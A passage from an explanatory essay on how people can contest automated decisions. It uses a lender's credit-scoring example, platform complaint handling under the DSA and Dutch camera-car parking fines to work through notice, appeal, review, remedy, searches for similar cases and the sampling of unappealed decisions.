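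In the lender's case, more appeals could either help or do harm. Suppose chatbots raise the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 10 to 30 percent, and the share of other refused people who appeal from 2 to 20 percent, as in the last row of the table. The lender then gets 4,100 appeals instead of 480, and at half an hour each they take 2,050 hours to review instead of 240. If the lender hires enough reviewers, it corrects 240 errors instead of 80. If it makes the existing reviewers hurry and they recognise fewer than 27 percent of the errors among the appealed decisions, it corrects fewer than before.

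Many more appeals would also lower the reversal rate. The lender might cite a rate of 6 percent as proof that most appeals are a waste of time, then add a fee or a longer form. This could deter the additional people with good cases as well as those without.

### Appeals decided by software

A deployer that receives more appeals than its staff can read may use software to decide them. The DSA limits this by barring platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requiring qualified staff to supervise the decisions. But a supervisor could satisfy the wording without reading most complaints.

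Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Meta apparently automates both moderation and complaint handling, and that this may be one reason for unjustified account suspensions. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, says the group has documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026 and that users have largely failed to get redress under the DSA. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the files that people will soon be able to attach to complaints, and what part automation will play.

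These reports don't measure how many complaints Meta automates or how many it gets wrong. The official figures don't show this either. Platforms' standard reports record how many complaints they received and whether they upheld or reversed the original decision, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains. A 40 percent reversal rate would look the same in these reports whether a platform had thousands of careful reviewers or none.

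Lyons and colleagues asked in 2019 whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision again. A lender that reran its formula on the same file would get the same result. A different system that could read the applicant's discharge letter might reach a better decision, possibly within minutes. But if that system was trained on past reviewers' decisions, it could repeat their mistakes. If applicants' chatbots learned which phrases made a reversal more likely, people could also win appeals through wording instead of evidence.

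The cost of human review is a weaker reason for full automation than it may seem. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints with reported results from the second half of 2025, they would need about 1.5 million hours. At 900 working hours each over six months, this would take roughly 1,700 people across all the platforms. Two minutes is too short for a complicated suspension, but many complaints are about a single post. Platforms could reduce the review time by having software grant obvious appeals and people decide the rest.

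### Figures that would settle the question

To show how well appeals work, deployers would have to publish the number of adverse decisions, appeals and reversals, and say whether software or a person decided at each stage. They should separate reversals that corrected an error from those that followed new documents or a missed deadline, and report how many people then received the treatment or loan, or got their account back. American regulators have proposed requiring health insurers to publish counts as well as percentages, though not separately for each type of treatment.

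Even complete appeal records would leave out people who never appealed. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must publish error rates for their automated moderation, but they calculate these rates themselves. Independent investigators should instead examine a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged, as the inspector general did for a week of Medicare Advantage denials.

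In the lender's case, 19,520 refused applicants did not appeal, and 900 of those refusals were wrong. If investigators re-examined a random 1,000 of the 19,520 refusals, they would expect to find about 46 errors and could estimate that between about 650 and 1,150 wrong refusals had gone unchallenged. They could also check all 400 rejected appeals and find the 20 errors that the reviewers missed. By comparing the unchallenged errors with the missed ones, the lender would know whether to spend its money on better reviewers or on helping more people appeal.

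## How to build a recourse procedure from notice to remedy

Advice, challenges, model corrections, human review and audits deal with different faults, so a lender can use all of them in one procedure, but connecting them is the hard part. A good explanation does little to help an applicant appeal if the form has no room for evidence, and a successful appeal helps only that applicant if nobody tells the developers about it.

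### Published frameworks

In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues use a framework they had compiled from earlier research. It lists five features of a contestable system: safeguards that limit what the system can do alone, controls for correcting its decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the whole system. It also lists six development practices: assessing possible harms before starting, involving the people affected, testing the system before release, monitoring it afterwards, teaching people how it works, and submitting to outside oversight. The framework is useful for spotting gaps, but Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated it.

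In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) try to measure contestability. They call a system contestable if the people it affects can challenge, examine and influence its current or future decisions. They rate a system on eight properties, divide each rating by its maximum, and take a weighted sum. They apply this scale to a bank that gives loan applicants generic explanations and a slow internal appeal.

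| Property | Weight | Bank's rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Who can challenge decisions | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Records | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Learning from challenges | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Audits | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of challenging | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |

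The paper gives the bank's total as 0.44, but the contributions add up to 0.51. More seriously, a high rating for one property can make up for a zero for another. A system with perfect explanations, records and audits would score 0.59 even if nobody could challenge its decisions. In another example, a hospital's X-ray system scores 0.55, more than the bank, although patients cannot contest a diagnosis.

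The parts of a procedure depend on each other, so adding up their scores is misleading. If notice, explanation, appeal, review and remedy each work for 80 percent of the people who reach them, only 33 percent get through all five. The questionnaire behind the scale is still a good checklist.

Administrative law is a better model for the order of the steps. In Australia, according to Lyons and colleagues, good practice is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond. After the decision, they receive notice of the outcome and instructions for seeking a review. They can request a statement of the facts found, the evidence and the reasons, then go to an internal reviewer and often an external one. But Robodebt happened under this system, so a deployer also needs a way to apply what it learns from one appeal to everyone else's case.

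### Parking fines in the Netherlands

Dutch parking enforcement shows how some of these parts work on a large scale. In Amsterdam, cars with cameras read number plates, and software checks each plate against a national register of permits and payments. If the driver does not pay within five minutes, an inspector checks four photos for exceptional circumstances, such as unloading, and can send a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. The parked car's owner can see the photos on a website and has six weeks to appeal.

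Many objections to parking fines succeed. The magazine LINDA. reported that Amsterdam upheld 66 percent of objections, Utrecht and Rotterdam 75 percent, and The Hague 37 percent. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), estimates that camera cars lead to 3 to 5 million fines a year nationwide. Owners object to 500,000 to 750,000 of them, and municipalities uphold 300,000 to 450,000 of the objections. The authority thinks that more than 10 percent of all camera-car fines are wrong.

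The causes are predictable. A photo taken from a passing car may not show that someone is unloading or has a disabled driver's parking card, which belongs to a person and normally isn't linked to a number plate. The authority found the same problems persisting in different municipalities, each looking for its own solution. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reports that the authority also considers objecting laborious and time-consuming. Hundreds of thousands of successful objections a year have corrected individual fines without removing the causes of the errors.

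Alfrink and colleagues' study suggests why. They made a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that detects rubbish, in which residents challenge the system and the city improves it. They then interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. Officials explained that staff could report faults through software connected to the developers' own, but residents could not. The city also had no way to use residents' feedback to retrain models. Contracts with suppliers typically lasted three years, and the city could not add new requirements until the next contract.

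Alfrink and colleagues conclude from these interviews that a city should let residents appeal decisions and comment on new systems, and should also look for patterns in the appeals and use them to change its software and policies. Seventeen people in one city are a small sample, but their account fits the national figures.

### Notice and reasons

Before a lender writes the notice that tells applicants about an automated decision, it has to decide which decisions they can contest. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) says designers should settle this at the start. If applicants can contest only refusals, someone who gets a smaller loan or a higher interest rate cannot appeal. Including those decisions would mean more work, but they can rest on the same mistakes as refusals.

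The lender could also make the refusal provisional for a week so that she can respond before it becomes final, though she would wait longer for a definite answer. This approach would be wrong for suspected fraud, since a warning could give a thief time to empty an account.

Late notice does most harm when a system decides repeatedly. A camera car may scan the same vehicle several times before the first letter arrives. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a resident who reported a new number plate but got nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp because the municipality had not saved the change properly. A deployer should give people time to read about one penalty before imposing another for the same reason.

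The applicant's letter should state that software scored her, list every fact it used with a date and source, and explain how to appeal. Many deployers tell people less than this. In the Dutch study, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the camera car in their notices, and only one told owners they could see the photos.

The letter should also justify the rule. Dignum, Michael and colleagues point out in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025) that a lender can truthfully explain that it considered someone's age without showing that it was entitled to. Here, the lender could state how much more often borrowers default after missing one payment.

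Publishing the weights would let her argue that three points is too much for one missed payment, but it would also help other applicants reach a score of 4 without becoming safer borrowers. A reasonable compromise is to give applicants all the facts and show the weights only to reviewers and regulators. The drawback is that applicants must rely on others to challenge the weights, which may be unreasonable when the stakes are higher. In a case that Lyons and colleagues discuss, Houston teachers lost their jobs because of a rating system whose developer kept its method secret. The teachers successfully argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the dismissals.

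### Correcting the file and asking what-if questions

The applicant notices that her file shows a debt of €10,000, although she has repaid €2,000 of it. She enters the lower debt in the lender's what-if tool, which returns "refuse". When she removes the missed payment, the result is "approve". She therefore knows that proving the repayment alone would not get her the loan.

The lender allows ten questions and does not show scores. By halving the range with each question, the applicant can still find the income she needs, between €30,000 and €50,000, to within about €20. With another ten, she could work out that a missed payment counts as much as €15,000 of income. A limit of ten protects the formula fairly well while letting people check a few facts. Someone who suspects discrimination may need many more questions, which the lender could allow through an independent adviser.

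If the missed payment were her namesake's, the case could end here. The lender would confirm the mistake with the credit bureau, rerun the formula and approve her with a score of 5. Software can do this within minutes because it requires no judgement, so an automated first look works best here. The lender could let software accept corrections but let only a person reject them. It should check the facts with the bureau instead of trusting uploaded documents, which people can forge.

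### An appeal with new evidence

She did miss the payment, so she appeals and attaches her hospital discharge letter. The appeal form could list common grounds. Dignum and colleagues suggest several, including factual errors, use of the wrong rule and different treatment of a similar person. A list helps people who don't know what counts as an argument, but the form also needs a free-text box, because nobody can foresee every relevant circumstance.

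Many people will need help contesting a decision. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports interviews about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals, and finds that people's ability to contest a decision depends on officials and third parties. The lender should therefore accept appeals by phone and from representatives. In Amsterdam, for example, one service objects to parking fines on drivers' behalf for free.

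Making appeals easier will also bring in more weak ones. Refusing a second appeal that contains nothing new is a better limit than a fee, which would deter people with a good case from appealing.

While she waits, the lender could reserve the money and the interest rate for 30 days. Otherwise, the car she wants to buy may be gone by the time she wins her appeal. Some applicants would appeal just to keep a rate while they looked for a better one, so the lender should allow only one hold per application.

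Interim relief matters more when a decision takes something away. In January 2025, only two of the nine Dutch municipalities suspended payment while they considered an objection, though a few others have since done so. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calculates that five fines in one day could grow to about €1,000, including clamping and towing, within three weeks. At 5 percent interest, waiting two months for a fine of €78.80 costs a municipality about 66 cents. Some drivers would object just to delay payment, but the municipality could charge interest to those whose objections fail.

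A platform should be more careful about restoring an account it suspects of fraud, but it could still let a suspended driver withdraw money already earned.

### Review and a reasoned answer

The reviewer should not work for the people who made the original decision or designed the formula. Six of the nine municipalities outsourced both parking checks and the handling of objections, sometimes to the same company. A company that judges complaints about its own fines has a reason to find few mistakes. A separate team costs more and may know less about the system, so the lender should let the team question the developers without making it report to them.

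Reviewers also need a way to get more evidence. Four municipalities relied entirely on staff who looked at photos in an office, and one news report found that such staff judged dozens of images a minute. Three others sent someone to the car in doubtful cases. The lender could similarly review every appeal briefly and investigate further if something is unclear. Here, the reviewer might only need to confirm the dates of the hospital stay.

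A 30-day deadline gives most reviewers enough time, but someone facing eviction needs an answer within days. Neither deadline can be met without enough staff. One Amsterdam official said the people handling freedom-of-information requests were two years behind.

The lender must also decide what happens if it misses the deadline. In the formal dialogue that Dignum and colleagues propose, the side that runs out of good arguments loses. A municipality could apply this idea by cancelling a parking fine when it answers late. Automatically approving a loan is riskier, because the borrower may be unable to repay it. The lender could instead send late cases to an outside ombudsman and pay for the review.

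The answer should address what the applicant wrote. In this example, the reviewer accepts that her hospital stay caused the missed payment, counts the missed payment as one point instead of three, and approves her with a score of 4.

### Remedy

The lender should offer her the loan on the terms available on the day it refused her. If she has meanwhile borrowed €8,000 elsewhere at 12 percent instead of 7, a three-month delay has cost her €100 in extra interest, which the lender should reimburse. It should also correct its records and inform any company to which it reported the refusal.

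The remedy for a benefit claimant is back-payment. A suspended driver needs the account, its customer ratings and the lost earnings back. Calculating each person's losses takes time, while fixed sums are quick but underpay those who lost the most. A deployer can offer a fixed sum and let people claim more if they have evidence of larger losses. The money should not come from the reviewers' budget, because that would give them a reason to uphold bad decisions.

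### Finding people with the same problem

The lender now knows that its formula can be too harsh on people who missed a payment while in hospital. Deducting one point instead of three for one such payment raises a score by two, so the change could help refused applicants who had a missed payment and scored at least 2. Suppose 1,500 of last year's 20,000 refused applicants fit this description. The lender has no record of who was in hospital, so it has to write to all 1,500 and ask. It should require the same evidence from them as from the first applicant.

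If the error had come from mixing up people with the same name, software could search for credit entries with a date of birth that differs from the applicant's. The lender would then contact only the people whose files contained a mismatch.

These searches also make the procedure fairer to people who don't complain. Amsterdam officials told Alfrink and colleagues that richer neighbourhoods report more litter and get better service as a result. Some officials were therefore wary of changing a system because of individual reports. But a search lets one person's complaint help others who lack the time or confidence to complain. One well-documented error should be enough to start a search, however few people have complained.

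The lender must decide how far back to search. Someone refused a loan five years ago may no longer want it, but a person who has spent five years repaying a false benefit debt will want the money back. The search should cover decisions that are still causing harm, as far back as the records allow.

### Updating the model

Reviewers can start making exceptions for hospital stays immediately, so the developers need not rush. If such cases are rare, it may be best to leave them to reviewers permanently, because adding a field to the application form would mean asking every applicant about their health.

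If the developers decide to change the formula, they should first check whose decisions would change. They can then run the new version alongside the old one for a month without acting on its results. This delays the improvement but may reveal new mistakes before they affect anyone. If a supplier owns the model, the lender needs a contract that requires the supplier to make corrections while the contract is in force.

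### Re-checking decisions that nobody appealed

Appeals cannot show how many errors affected people who did not object. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an example in which 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, two objections and one cancelled fine. It then assumes that one more fine was wrong but the owner did not object, which doubles the share of wrong fines from one in 11 to two in 11. The authority points out that municipalities can replace such guesses only by checking a random sample.

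Suppose 5 percent of the lender's unappealed refusals are wrong. A random sample of 500 will contain about 25 wrong ones, though chance could easily make it 16 or 34. If careful reviewers find 25, the lender can estimate an error rate of 5 percent, with a margin of about two percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019

Halving this margin would require a sample four times as large. At an hour per case, 500 cases would take one person more than three months.

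Reviewers' own mistakes can distort the estimate in either direction.

| Reviewers | Wrong refusals they identify | Correct refusals they call wrong | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 25 of 25 | 0 of 475 | 5% |
| Miss a fifth of the errors | 20 of 25 | 0 of 475 | 4% |
| Also call 3% of correct refusals wrong | 20 of 25 | 14 of 475 | 6.8% |

The reviewers in the last row miss errors, yet they make the lender look worse than it is, because there are so many correct refusals for them to misjudge. The lender can adjust for this if it knows how accurate they are:

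Error rate = (q − f) ÷ (c − f)

Here q is the share of the sample that reviewers call wrong. As in the earlier formula for human review, c is the share of wrong refusals that they call wrong, and f is the share of correct refusals that they call wrong. In the last row, this gives an error rate of (0.068 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 5 percent. Planted cases can provide estimates of c and f, but a small mistake in f can noticeably change the result. If the true value of f were 2 percent instead of 3, the same results would imply an error rate of 6.2 percent.

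A safeguard that takes less work is to have a second reviewer independently check the 34 refusals that the first called wrong. If both are equally accurate, the second will confirm about 16 of the 20 real errors and almost none of the 14 false ones. Both reviewers will catch the same 64 percent of all errors (0.8 × 0.8), so the estimated total is again 25 (16 ÷ 0.64). This estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

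The reviewers will miss hospital stays if they look only at the lender's files, so they should invite everyone in the sample to send information. The lender should report how many people reply and correct the mistakes the reviewers find, as it would after an appeal.

### What to publish

Besides its counts of adverse decisions, appeals and reversals, a deployer should publish three figures each year, separately for the main groups of people it makes decisions about:

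- The estimated share of unappealed decisions that are wrong, with its margin of error
- The typical time from appeal to remedy, and the time for the slowest tenth of cases
- The number of people who received a remedy without appealing

The error rate should be a share of adverse decisions, not of everyone the system checked. In the Dutch example, two wrong fines are 0.2 percent of the 1,000 scans but 18 percent of the 11 fines.

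Outsiders can use these figures to estimate what share of its mistakes the deployer corrects. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and corrects 80 of those refusals on appeal. If it finds and corrects another 120 by searching for similar cases, this share rises from 8 to 20 percent, although its reversal rate on appeal stays the same. An independent auditor should choose the random sample and check some of the results, because a lender that looks less carefully for its mistakes will appear to make fewer of them.
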